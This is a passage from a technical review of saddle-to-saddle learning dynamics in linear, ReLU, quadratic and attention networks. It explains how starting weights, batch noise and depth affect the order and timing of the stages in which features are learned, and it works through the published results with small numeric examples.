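so the neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility, $2\int U\,dt$, reaches $-\ln r(0)$. The first neuron to reach its threshold activates. The active neurons then settle into their best fit and the error changes. The dormant neurons carry on from the lengths and directions they have already reached, but with new utilities.

In a linear network with whitened inputs, a neuron aligned with a mode of singular value $s$ has utility $s/2$, which recovers the escape time $\ln(1/r(0))/s$. The seed again affects this time through a logarithm. Neurons that start at $10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ have thresholds of 13.8 and 13.1, so about 6% more utility would be enough to offset starting at half the size. The starting direction also matters, since a neuron's utility can be low until it turns toward a useful direction.

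Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient flow, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights. A general proof is still open. (At degenerate saddles, their threshold is a power of the starting size instead of a logarithm.)

### Random training batches

The seed also affects training by determining the batches. Corlouer and colleagues studied this in deep linear networks by modelling SGD as gradient flow plus random noise. The noise is the difference between the gradient on one batch and the average gradient over all the data, so its size depends on the current weights.

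For whitened inputs and weights that stay balanced and aligned, they derived a separate equation for the strength $w$ of each mode. In a network with $L$ layers of weights, it has the form

$$dw = \left[L\,(s-w)\,w^{2(L-1)/L} + m(w)\right]dt + \sqrt{D(w)}\,dB.$$

The first term in the brackets is the speed under gradient flow, which for two layers is the familiar $2w(s-w)$. The term $m(w)$ is a small average push that the noise adds, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. $dB$ stands for the random kicks, and the diffusion $D(w)$ is the rate at which they add variance:

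$$D(w) = \frac{\eta}{b}\,L^2\left[2(s-w)^2+\sigma^2\right]w^{4(L-1)/L}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the batch size, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of any random errors in the training labels.

The diffusion vanishes at $w=0$, so a mode that is almost absent from the output receives almost no noise. In this model, noise therefore cannot suddenly push a weak mode ahead. If the labels have no errors, the diffusion also vanishes at $w=s$, when the network has fully learned the mode.

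Without label errors, the size of the kicks, $\sqrt{D}$, is exactly $\sqrt{2\eta/b}$ times the gradient-flow speed. Each mode therefore follows roughly its usual curve, but sometimes a little faster and sometimes a little slower. With a learning rate of 0.005 and one example per batch, the factor is 0.1. If we ignore the small average effects of the noise, the time at which a two-layer network half-learns a mode has a standard deviation of about $0.1\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the time it would take without noise. For the modes with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the standard deviations are about 0.22, 0.27 and 0.38. These spreads are smaller than those from the starting weights, and much smaller than the gaps of 2.4 and 7.2 between the modes' learning times.

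The diffusion is zero at both ends, so it peaks in between. Without label errors, the peak is at $w = s/2$ for two layers and $w = 0.6s$ for four. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that one can predict from the noise when the network will finish learning a mode. This gives little advance notice, though, because the noise peaks exactly when the mode is growing fastest, and by then the loss is already falling. Label errors move the peak later and, in a two-layer network, remove it once $\sigma$ exceeds $s/2$.

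Label errors also keep a mode fluctuating after the network has learned it. For two layers with $s=1$, a label variance of 0.1 and $\eta/b = 0.005$, the paper's formula gives these fluctuations a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is far too small to undo a stage.

Most of the experiments used a 12×12 target matrix with singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The networks usually had two or four layers and small random starting weights, and by default they trained on one fresh example per step. The measured diffusion along each mode rose and fell much as the formula predicts, peaking before the network had fully learned the mode. The peak was roughly proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size.

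These results did not depend on perfectly balanced or aligned weights. Most of the unwanted signals between modes stayed small, but a few rose briefly while the network was learning a mode. Weights that started unbalanced became more balanced relative to their size as they grew, though never as balanced as weights that started balanced.

Corlouer and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a target with five singular values. The network learned them in the same order with SGD as with gradient descent, but SGD took longer.

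The noisy equation predicts the order better than the timing. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous model took about 30. The order can evidently hold even with very noisy batches. However, the paper does not report how many seeds the experiments used, and the singular values in the main task are well separated, so the experiments don't show how often the order would fail if those values were closer together.

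### Noise that determines the next saddle

In other systems, noise can change which saddles a run visits. Bakhtin (2007), in *Noisy heteroclinic networks*, analysed systems where paths lead from one saddle to another and small, persistent noise pushes in every direction. As the noise size $\varepsilon$ shrinks, a run spends a time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ near each saddle and moves between saddles comparatively quickly. It leaves each saddle along the direction of fastest growth, but it can go either way along that direction. The two ways can lead to different saddles, and the noise can determine which one the run takes.

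One of his examples has three coordinates and six saddles, one on the positive side and one on the negative side of each axis. A run always goes from a saddle on axis 1 to one on axis 2, then to one on axis 3, then back to axis 1. At each move, it can land on either side. The order of the axes is therefore fixed even though the exact sequence of saddles is random.

The noise may matter at every saddle or only at the first, depending on how much a run retains of its earlier path. Suppose a run arrives at a saddle along one direction and leaves along another, in which it grows at rate 2. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, leaving takes about 6.9 units of time. If the displacement along the arrival direction shrinks at rate 1, it falls from 1 to about $10^{-3}$ in that time, which is still a thousand times larger than the noise, so it can determine which way the run turns at the next saddle. If the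 displacement shrinks at rate 3, it falls to about $10^{-9}$, which is smaller than the noise, so the noise determines the next turn.

Bakhtin worked out the consequences for a two-dimensional system with three saddles and four final exits. When the shrinking is faster than the growth, a run takes the four exits with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. When the shrinking is slower, the probabilities are 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2, because the random turn at the first saddle fixes all the later turns.

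The theorem does not apply directly to most networks. It requires a single fastest direction at each saddle, but in a linear network any hidden neuron can carry the strongest mode at the same rate. Kunin and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their picture of jumps between saddles, replacing vanishing noise with vanishing starting weights.

It still helps explain why batch noise doesn't change the order in the linear case. The two-weight network can also leave the origin in two ways, with $a$ and $b$ both becoming positive or both becoming negative. Their product is positive either way, so the network learns the same mode and produces the same outputs. The seed determines the signs of the weights, but the signs don't affect the order of the stages.

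The order would vary between seeds if one end of the fastest direction led the network to learn feature A next and the other end led it to learn feature B. With symmetric starting weights, about half the seeds would give each order. Smaller starting weights would not make the order consistent, because the ordering condition requires a gap in growth rates and both ends grow at the same rate. The order could vary even without batch noise, since the sign of $Z$ in the starting weights can already determine which end the run moves toward.

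The two kinds of noise also differ at the saddle, where Bakhtin's noise acts at full strength but the batch noise along an unlearned mode shrinks along with the mode's strength. Corlouer and colleagues cite a related result that in linear networks with a penalty on large weights, batch noise can move a network to a lower rank but not back to a higher one. But Bakhtin and Chen showed that even noise that never fades rarely sends a run out along a slower direction. If the growth rates are well separated and the noise is small, whether the order repeats depends mainly on whether both ends of the fastest direction lead the network to learn the same feature.

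## Degenerate saddles, where the starting weights keep their influence

Near a strict saddle, a mode with a higher growth rate eventually overcomes any fixed head start another mode has, and smaller starting weights give it more time to do so. But in a linear network with three or more layers, the origin is a degenerate saddle, and in the simplest model the effect of a head start there never fades.

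### A power law for the escape time

Suppose a network has $N$ linear layers, whitened inputs, and balanced, aligned weights, as in the two-layer case. Each mode then has the same weight $u$ in every layer, and its strength in the output is $w = u^N$. Without batch noise, the earlier equation for the strength of a mode gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = N\,w^{2-2/N}\,(s-w), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = u^{N-1}\,(s-u^N).$$

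For $N \geq 3$, the growth of $u$ relative to its size is about $s\,u^{N-2}$, which is tiny while $u$ is tiny. A mode that starts at $a$ follows

$$\frac{1}{u^{N-2}} \approx \frac{1}{a^{N-2}} - (N-2)\,s\,t$$

until it nears its full strength. The right side falls at a steady rate, and $u$ shoots up as it approaches zero. The escape time is therefore about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{(N-2)\,s\,a^{N-2}}.$$

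With three layers, $s=3$ and $a=0.01$, this gives 33.3. The full equation puts the half-learned point at 33.1, so the approximation is good.

Now let the seed set the starting weight to $a = \varepsilon|Z|$, with $Z$ again a normal draw. For two layers, the escape time was $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/s$ plus a random term, $-\ln|Z|/s$. For $N\geq3$, the random part multiplies the whole wait:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{(N-2)\,s\,\varepsilon^{N-2}} \times \frac{1}{|Z|^{N-2}}.$$

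Doubling the starting weight therefore halves the escape time with three layers and quarters it with four, whereas with two layers it only makes escape earlier by $0.69/s$. As a result, escape times vary much more between seeds in the deeper networks. With $s=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the middle 80% of seeds escape between times 1.4 and 2.2 with two layers, and between 20 and 265 with three.

This changes what happens when a weaker mode starts larger than a stronger one. In the table below, the weaker mode always starts twice as large.

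| Layers | Start of the stronger mode | Start of the weaker mode | Escape with $s=3$ | Escape with $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 333 | 250 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

With three layers, the network learns the weaker mode first at both scales. Shrinking all the starting weights tenfold makes both modes take ten times longer to learn, so the ratio of their learning times doesn't change. With two layers, the network learns the stronger mode first, and that mode's lead grows as the starting weights shrink.

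In general, the weaker of two modes in an $N$-layer network is learned first if it starts larger than the stronger mode by a factor of more than $(s_1/s_2)^{1/(N-2)}$. For singular values of 3 and 2, that factor is 1.5 with three layers, 1.22 with four and 1.11 with six, regardless of the overall scale of the starting weights. In a two-layer network, the required factor is 4.6 when the stronger mode starts at 0.01, and it grows as the starting weights shrink.

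If the two modes start from independent normal draws, the weaker one is learned first on about 37% of seeds with three layers and 44% with four. With two layers and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this happened on about one seed in 1,500. To reduce the three-layer figure to 1%, the singular values would have to differ by a factor of about 64.

Deeper networks separate the stages very cleanly when the modes start equal, as *The Implicit Bias of Depth* also found. The trouble comes from unequal starts rather than from depth itself. If both modes start at 0.01 in the three-layer network, the first escapes at time 33 and the second at time 50. When the first escapes, the second has grown to only 0.03 in each layer, so its strength in the output is about 0.00003.

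### Do random weights behave like independent modes?

The calculation above gives each mode its own chain of weights, with its own starting size. This is true only on the invariant manifold. In a network with random weight matrices, the modes share their middle layers.

Sharing turns out to help the stronger mode. Take a three-layer network in which two modes both pass through one connection of weight $m$ in the middle layer. Let $p_1$ be the stronger mode's weight in the first and last layers, and $p_2$ the weaker mode's. Near the origin,

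$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = s_1\,m\,p_1, \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = s_2\,m\,p_2.$$

Both growth rates contain the same $m$, so however $m$ changes,

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1(0)} = \left(\frac{p_2}{p_2(0)}\right)^{s_1/s_2}.$$

Two modes in a two-layer network follow this relation exactly. If the stronger mode has a singular value of 3 and a starting weight of 0.01, and the weaker has a singular value of 2 and a starting weight of 0.02, the weaker mode is at 0.093 when the stronger one reaches 0.1. If both start ten times smaller, the weaker mode is only at 0.043 by then, and if they start a hundred times smaller, it is at 0.02. Smaller starting weights therefore favour the stronger mode in this case.

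Jacot and colleagues proved a general version of this. Close to the origin, the loss of an $N$-layer linear network is approximately a constant plus a polynomial whose terms all have degree $N$. Shrinking all the starting weights by a factor of ten then produces the same path at a tenth of the size, and the run takes $10^{N-2}$ times as long to follow it. The direction of the weight vector therefore turns the same way whatever the starting scale, which only determines how far it can turn before the weights become large.

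For each singular value, there are directions in which the weights can grow without turning. But the directions for weaker singular values are unstable, because a small component of the strongest mode, attached to the same hidden path, grows faster and pulls the weights away. If the starting weights are random and small enough, they almost always have time to turn toward the strongest mode, as long as they don't get stuck at a saddle.

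So the 37% figure describes an idealized start, and with fully random matrices the chance of a swap has no such permanent lower limit. How small the starting weights must be depends on the seed, because weights that start very close to a weaker mode's direction can still grow large before they turn away.

The starting weights still affect timing even when the order of learning is fixed. Two random starts take different paths and different times to leave the origin. Shrinking both starts multiplies both times by the same factor, so if one run takes twice as long as the other, it will still take about twice as long after we shrink the weights.

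Wider networks can reduce this spread by averaging over more random weights. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000 with ten seeds each, and the loss curves varied less between seeds as the width grew.

### The first two saddles

How small the weights have to be also depends on the width, because a wide layer adds up many small contributions. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of the starting weights to $1/\text{width}^{\gamma}$ and found a threshold at $\gamma=1$ as the width grows. For example:

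- With four layers and $\gamma = 3/4$, making the network a hundred times wider brings the nearest global minimum about 5.6 times closer and puts the nearest saddle about 1.8 times further away.
- With $\gamma = 2$, the same change brings the nearest saddle ten times closer, while the distance to the nearest minimum stays about the same.

At $\gamma = 1$, both distances stay roughly constant. The saddle-to-saddle picture applies when $\gamma > 1$, and the proofs cover the extreme case where the width is fixed and the starting weights shrink to zero.

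In that limit, Jacot and colleagues proved that the run leaves the origin along a rotated copy of the path taken by a network with one neuron in each hidden layer. The data determine the one-neuron path, and the seed affects the rotation and the escape time. The theorem requires random Gaussian starting weights. It also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's overall matrix to have a unique largest singular value at the origin. For the squared error, this gradient is proportional to the input-output correlation matrix.

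For two or three layers, the result holds with probability 1. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues could only guarantee a probability of at least 1/2, because they couldn't rule out that some runs get stuck at other saddles connected to the origin. In the polynomial approximation, those saddles have the same loss as the origin, so a run that starts below that loss can't end at one of them. Flipping the sign of every weight in the first layer turns a start above the origin's loss into one below it, so half of random starts are below it. The researchers conjecture that the true probability is 1.

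The one-neuron path ends at a rank-one solution. If that solution doesn't fit the data and the network is wide enough, it is a saddle of the full network, and the run passes arbitrarily close to it when the starting weights are small enough. One conjecture is that the run then continues as in greedy low-rank learning, with each stage following the path of a network that has one more neuron per layer than the last. The seed would again affect only the rotation and the times.

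In one experiment, a four-layer network of width 100 was trained to recover a 10×10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The loss had three plateaus, which matches saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2.

A proof for the later saddles faces two obstacles. First, the argument at the origin relies on the starting weights pointing in a random direction. But training has already shaped the path a run takes to the second saddle, so the run might approach from one of the rare directions that lead somewhere else. (Adding a little random noise on arrival would solve this problem.) Second, with more than two layers, the loss near the second saddle curves upward in some directions and is flat in others, so it no longer looks like the simple polynomial at the origin.

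### When only some layers start small

So far, every layer has started at a similar scale. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) started only the first $r$ layers at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at ordinary size. They found that $r$ determines the form of the escape law, and the total depth affects only the constant in front.

A chain of single linear neurons shows why. The ordinary-sized layers barely move during the escape, so they just multiply the signal by a roughly fixed number. The $r$ small layers then grow like a network with $r$ layers. If that fixed number and the signal strength are both 1, and the run escapes when the small weights reach 0.1, the times are:

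| Small layers | Growth of the time as $\varepsilon$ shrinks | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | levels off | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | $1/\varepsilon$ | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 4,950 | about 500,000 |

A ten-layer network with two small layers therefore follows the same logarithmic law as a two-layer network. With three or more small layers, the time follows a power law, and the constant in front can depend on the seed.

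Rawal and DeWeese proved this law for nonlinear networks with a single output, trained by gradient flow on the squared error. The neurons' response has to be smooth, pass through zero and have a positive slope there, as with tanh. The balance between layers, which is constant in linear networks, drifts in nonlinear ones at a rate that depends on

$$z\,\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the neuron's response to an input $z$. For tanh this is about $-\tfrac{2}{3}z^3$, which is less than a millionth at $z=0.01$. The drift is so small near the saddle that the linear analysis survives until the run escapes.

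The signal strength in their law is $\Gamma = \lVert\mathbb{E}[yx]\rVert$, the length of the average of $yx$, where $y$ is the output and $x$ is the input vector. With one output, the input-output correlation matrix has a single row, and $\Gamma$ is its only nonzero singular value. The escape time is proportional to $1/\Gamma$, as long as other properties of the problem stay within fixed bounds.

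The law doesn't specify its constant factor, so the experiments test how the time changes with $\varepsilon$ and $\Gamma$. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant at the smallest $\varepsilon$ for each number of layers, then predicted the times at larger $\varepsilon$. The predictions agreed closely with the median time over 12 random starts. With four small layers and three smooth responses, the fitted constant changed by less than 10% as $\varepsilon$ grew fivefold, which by itself reduces $1/\varepsilon^2$ by a factor of 25.

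They also used handwritten digits and small photographs as inputs. A constant fitted to one condition with digits predicted the escape times for other targets and for the photographs. The predictions also held under ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the network's starting output correlates positively with the linear part of the target, by more than a minimum amount relative to its size. Whether this holds depends on the seed. Shrinking the weights doesn't make it more likely, so the theorem doesn't cover the seeds that fail it.

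### Several features can leave the saddle together

With a single output, the first escape need not separate the target's features. Rawal and DeWeese considered targets that are sums of nonlinear features, each depending on the input along one direction. Near the saddle, the network is almost linear and its gradient depends on the target only through $\mathbb{E}[yx]$. This is a single vector however many features the target has, so the network's output grows along one direction.

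Suppose the inputs are whitened and the target has three features with perpendicular directions and amplitudes 3, 2 and 1. Once the weights have grown well beyond their starting size, the network's correlations with the three features grow together, in a ratio close to 3:2:1. A linear network with three outputs and singular values of 3, 2 and 1 would instead learn three modes at separate times. In their simulations, Rawal and DeWeese could predict the curves for the other two features from the curve for the first, without fitting anything to those two.

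The features can also cancel. With whitened inputs, two equally strong features at an angle $\theta$ give a signal proportional to $\sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$. This is 1.41 at 90 degrees and 0.17 at 170 degrees, so the escape takes about eight times as long, though neither feature is weaker. In an experiment that rotated two features, the escape slowed by about the predicted amount. Across 18 conditions, predictions of the escape time from $\Gamma$ had an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% for predictions that added the features' strengths, ignoring their angle. If the features cancel completely, $\Gamma$ is zero and the theory makes no prediction.

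The theorem covers only the linear part of each feature, up to the first escape, so it doesn't rule out stages later on. The remaining part of the target is nonlinear, and the network may well learn it one feature at a time. Rawal and DeWeese leave this open, along with the case of several outputs.

### Escape directions in ReLU networks

Many networks use the ReLU response, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Because of the kink at zero, a ReLU network isn't approximately linear, however small its weights are. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how training moves such a network away from the origin, where all the weights are zero.

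We can still separate the weights' length from their direction, because doubling every weight in an $N$-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by $2^N$. An escape direction is again one in which the weights can grow without changing direction. Each escape direction has a speed, which takes the place of the singular value, and the optimal escape direction is the one with the highest speed.

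In linear networks, every layer has rank one along this direction. Bantzis and colleagues proved that the deeper layers of a ReLU network are approximately rank one as well. At layer $\ell$, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell}-c},$$

where $c$ depends on the data and the escape speed, and the bound applies once $\ell > c^2$. This is a loose bound. Even with $c=1$, it says nothing until about layer 81, where it first drops below 100%.

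Trained networks came much closer to rank one than the bound requires. After the first escape in a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value appeared toward the end of training.

The early layers can have a higher rank, though, as a small example shows. Eight points are spaced evenly around a circle, with alternating labels of $+1$ and $-1$. A single ReLU neuron aimed at one point responds with 1 there and 0.71 at each of its two neighbours, which have the opposite label. The neighbours' combined response is larger by 0.41, and this is the best speed for a three-layer network whose layers all have rank one. With four neurons in the first layer, the network can respond at only two opposite points, which share a label, and this gives a speed of 0.5 with a first layer of rank two.

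Bantzis and colleagues trained networks on this example, keeping the length of the weights fixed so that only their direction could change. Only some runs found a direction faster than 0.41, and wider networks did so more often. The seed can therefore affect which function a ReLU network starts to learn, as well as when it starts.

Starting with smaller weights won't stop a ReLU network from settling in a slower direction if that direction is stable. Smaller weights give the run more time to turn, but extra time won't move it out of a stable direction, and the starting scale doesn't affect the path it takes to get there. In a linear network, the slower directions are unstable, so a run with more time will usually leave them.

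Greater width may help, since a larger set of random neurons is more likely to contain a group that already resembles the fastest direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently wide networks find this direction. But they note that finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so in the worst case the required width may grow exponentially.

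## Nested saddles and why later stages are more complex

After leaving the origin, a linear network with small starting weights seems to pass a saddle of rank one, then one of rank two, and so on. At each saddle, the network does as well as a narrower network could. Nonlinear networks have similar saddles, largely regardless of the data, because the loss surface of a wide network contains copies of the stationary points (places where the gradient is zero) of every narrower network of the same kind.

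### A narrow solution in a wider network

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. When a narrow network is at a stationary point, we can add a neuron without changing the outputs, either by duplicating an existing neuron and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies, or by adding one that contributes nothing. In both cases, the wider network is also at a stationary point.

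We can check this by hand on a network with two inputs and one quadratic neuron, whose output is $v(u\cdot x)^2$. It has two training examples:

- the input $(1,0)$, with target $3$
- the input $(0,1)$, with target $-2$

The network outputs $vu_1^2$ for the first example and $vu_2^2$ for the second. These can't have opposite signs, so one neuron can't fit both examples. The best it can do is fit the first, for example with $v=3$ and $u=(1,0)$. The errors (target minus output) are then $0$ and $-2$, and the squared error is 4, compared with 13 for a network that outputs only zeros.

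If $e$ is the error on an example, gradient flow on half the squared error changes each neuron's weights according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \sum e\,(u\cdot x)^2, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = 2v\sum e\,(u\cdot x)\,x,$$

where the sums run over the examples. Both are zero here, because the first example has no error and the second doesn't activate the neuron.

Now add a second neuron with the same incoming weights, and give the two neurons outgoing weights of 1 and 2. The outputs and errors stay the same. Each outgoing weight has the same zero gradient as the original. The gradient for each neuron's incoming weights is the original gradient multiplied by that neuron's share of the outgoing weight, one third or two thirds, so it is also zero. This holds for any smooth response. It also holds for any split that adds up to 3, such as 4 and $-1$, so a single stationary point of the narrow network becomes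 a line of them in the wider one.

We can instead add a silent neuron by setting its outgoing weight and both its incoming weights to zero. Setting only the outgoing weight to zero is not enough. With $v=0$ and $u=(0,1)$, the neuron contributes nothing to the output, but it responds to the second example, so $dv/dt=-2$ and training immediately moves $v$ away from zero.

The new stationary point may be a saddle or a local minimum. When the two copies have outgoing weights of 1 and 2, it is a local minimum, because small changes can't make the output negative and so can't bring the squared error below 4. With weights of 4 and $-1$, it is a saddle, because the second neuron can turn slightly toward the second example and produce a negative output there. The network computes the same function in both cases.

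Fukumizu and Amari found a general condition under which a line of duplicates contains both saddles and local minima, and proved that the silent neurons they studied always give saddles. They suggested that mixed lines could cause long plateaus. If training uses one example at a time, its random steps can move the weights back and forth along the flat stretch of local minima until they reach the saddles by chance.

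### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Suppose two neurons have exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights. They give the same response to every input, and the error affects them both in the same way, so gradient flow changes their weights equally. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two neurons,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1-\theta_2)=0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \theta_1=\theta_2.$$

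The neurons therefore stay equal, so the settings in which they are equal form an invariant manifold. On this manifold, one neuron with twice the outgoing weight could replace the pair.

Zhang and colleagues proved that some kinds of network have further invariant manifolds:

- If a neuron with zero incoming weights gives no response, a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero.
- In a ReLU network without biases, a neuron whose weights are a positive multiple of another's keeps that ratio. If one neuron has twice the weights of another, a single neuron with five times the smaller one's outgoing weight can replace both.
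- In a linear network, a neuron whose weights are a weighted sum of other neurons' weights keeps that relation.

Each independent relation of this kind reduces the effective width by one. For example, a ten-neuron network with two pairs of equal neurons, and no other such relations, has an effective width of eight.

These manifolds provide paths between saddles. From a saddle with effective width $h$, a carefully chosen push can break just one relation. The run then stays on a manifold with effective width $h+1$ and approaches a stationary point there. If $h+1$ units are too few to fit the data, this point can be the next saddle.

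The theorems apply to any training data and to layers inside deep networks. But they don't show that ordinary training follows these paths, since a random perturbation would usually break many relations at once. Training follows them only if something makes one unit or direction grow much faster than the rest.

### What counts as a unit

Zhang and colleagues describe a layer as a sum of units,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H}\phi(x;u_i)\,v_i,$$

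where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $i$, and $\phi$ is its response. What this means depends on the type of network:

| Network | Unit | Later solutions have | Weights on the middle plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hidden neuron | Higher rank | All along one direction |
| ReLU | Hidden neuron | More kinks, where the response changes slope | Proportional to one another |
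| Convolutional | Kernel, a small filter applied across the input | More distinct kernels | As in the linear or ReLU case |
| Quadratic | Hidden neuron | More active neurons | One neuron large, the rest near zero |
| Linear self-attention | Attention head, which combines information from different positions | More active heads | One head large, the rest near zero |

The experiments used six two-layer networks, including both a linear and a ReLU version of the convolutional network, and trained them on tasks that needed two units. The linear and ReLU networks had 50 units and starting weights of around $10^{-6}$. The quadratic and attention networks had 10 units and starting weights of around 0.005. Some tasks were tiny, with only two training examples for the fully connected ReLU network. The attention network had to infer a linear rule from 32 examples in its input.

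All six networks paused at a saddle where they computed a function that one unit could compute, then moved to a two-unit solution. The plateaus look alike in the loss curves, but Zhang and colleagues trace them to two different mechanisms.

### Directions that separate because of the data

In a linear network, a unit of complexity doesn't have to be a single neuron. Near the origin, every neuron's weights grow fastest along the strongest mode of the input-output correlation matrix. If the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$ and the two largest singular values are $s_1 > s_2$, then by the time the strongest component reaches a size of about 1, the rest have a size of roughly

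$$\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and singular values of 3 and 2, this is about 0.01. The weights are then nearly rank one and lie close to a manifold on which the network has an effective width of one, however many neurons it has. With singular values of 3 and 2.9, it is about 0.6, and the directions barely separate.

This is a theorem about the simplified equations near the origin. Zhang and colleagues extend it to later saddles with a heuristic argument. They remove from the correlation matrix what the network has already learned, and the strongest remaining direction then grows fastest. If several directions tie for the largest singular value, the network learns them together, and its effective width rises by more than one.

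The heuristic doesn't fully determine which saddle comes next. A linear network with three modes has three rank-one solutions, one for each mode, and three rank-two solutions, one for each pair. With whitened inputs and small, aligned weights, the singular values determine which of these the run approaches, but Zhang and colleagues consider the general case an open problem.

### Units that separate because of their starting weights

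In quadratic networks, a unit's growth rate depends on its own size, so a unit that starts larger also grows faster.

We can see this in the two-example task. Suppose that one neuron responds only to the first example and has a positive outgoing weight $a$, and another responds only to the second and has a negative outgoing weight of size $b$. If each neuron's incoming weight is $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of its outgoing weight, gradient flow keeps that ratio, and while the outputs are small,

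$$\frac{da}{dt} = 6a^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=4b^2.$$

If the first neuron starts at $a_0$, it follows $a(t)=1/(1/a_0-6t)$ and takes off at about time $1/(6a_0)$. If both neurons start at 0.01, the first takes off at time 16.7 and the second at time 25. But if the second starts at 0.02, it takes off at time 12.5, when the first has reached only 0.04. The network then learns the $-2$ before the 3, even though the $-2$ has the weaker signal.

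As in the idealized three-layer linear network, shrinking both starting weights by the same factor separates the take-offs more clearly but doesn't change their order.

Zhang and colleagues derived a similar result for random starting weights of size $\varepsilon$. By the time one unit reaches a size of about 1, the others are still of order $\varepsilon$. Their derivation relies partly on order-of-magnitude estimates. In it, a unit with a positive outgoing weight grows along the strongest positive direction in the data, and a unit with a negative outgoing weight grows along the strongest negative direction. They assume the data have both kinds of direction, as the two-example task does.

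When one unit is large and the rest are near zero, the weights are again close to a manifold on which the network has an effective width of one. At the next saddle, one of the remaining units again outgrows the others. Zhang and colleagues offer this account, and the one for linear networks, as an explanation of why gradient descent behaves like the procedure in *Alternating Gradient Flows*.

Units are also conjectured to separate when the response is cubic or a higher power, and a simulation with cubic neurons agreed with this. For other smooth responses, the prediction depends on the lowest power that remains when the weights are close to zero. For example, $\tanh(z)$ is approximately $z$, so directions separate first, while $z\tanh(z)$ is approximately $z^2$, so units separate first.

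### Width, signal strengths and starting weights

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested on linear networks and linear self-attention. They gave each task three features, with strengths proportional to $n^{-\kappa}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and scaled to sum to 1. With $\kappa=1$, the strengths are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. With $\kappa=0$, they are equal.

The first experiments varied the width with $\kappa=1$. Adding neurons hardly changed the loss curves of linear networks, since the data determine how quickly each direction grows. In linear self-attention, extra heads shortened the plateaus. More heads mean more random draws, which make the largest starting weights larger and closer to one another. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit grows as $dv/dt=v^2$ from a starting value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. If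 the two largest starting values equal their averages, the gap between the first two take-offs is about 35 with 10 units and about 7 with 100.

Next they varied $\kappa$, using 100 neurons in the linear network and 25 heads in the attention model. Lowering $\kappa$ shortened the plateaus in both. At $\kappa=0$, the linear network had only the initial plateau, after which its effective width jumped straight from zero to three. The attention model kept its later plateaus because its heads still started at different sizes.

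Making all the random starting weights larger, again with $\kappa=1$, gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate weight sizes the plateaus were less distinct, but the solutions still generally became more complex over time.

The loss of a linear network can also plateau when the network starts with large weights, if those weights have low rank apart from a small random perturbation. The loss falls exponentially at first, because the run starts far from any saddle, and levels off later as the run approaches one. If the starting rank is already high enough for the task, the loss falls exponentially without a plateau, even though the weights end up with the low-rank structure of a network that has learned its features. An exponential loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is in the lazy regime.

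Similar plateaus appeared with real images. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using batches of 64 and starting weights of around $10^{-6}$. In each case the loss fell abruptly twice, as the first and second singular values of the incoming weights grew, while the third stayed close to zero.

For the linear network, the singular value that governs the first plateau was 4.20 for zeros and ones and 4.62 for threes and fives. For the second plateau, the values were 3.90 and 1.38. The theory predicts first plateaus of similar length for both pairs, but a much longer second plateau for threes and fives. The loss curves roughly matched this. The comparison is a useful test because the singular values come from the data rather than from a fit to the curves.

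### Two conditions, and why tanh fails the first

According to Zhang and colleagues, saddle-to-saddle dynamics depends on two conditions:

1. When a run leaves a saddle, its path has to stay close to an invariant manifold that adds only one or a few effective units.
2. The run has to start close to an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than it needs to fit the data.

Large random weights usually fail the second condition, because they are far from all of these manifolds. A task that one unit can solve also fails it. For example, a linear network with a single output never needs more than rank one, so there is no later saddle for training to approach.

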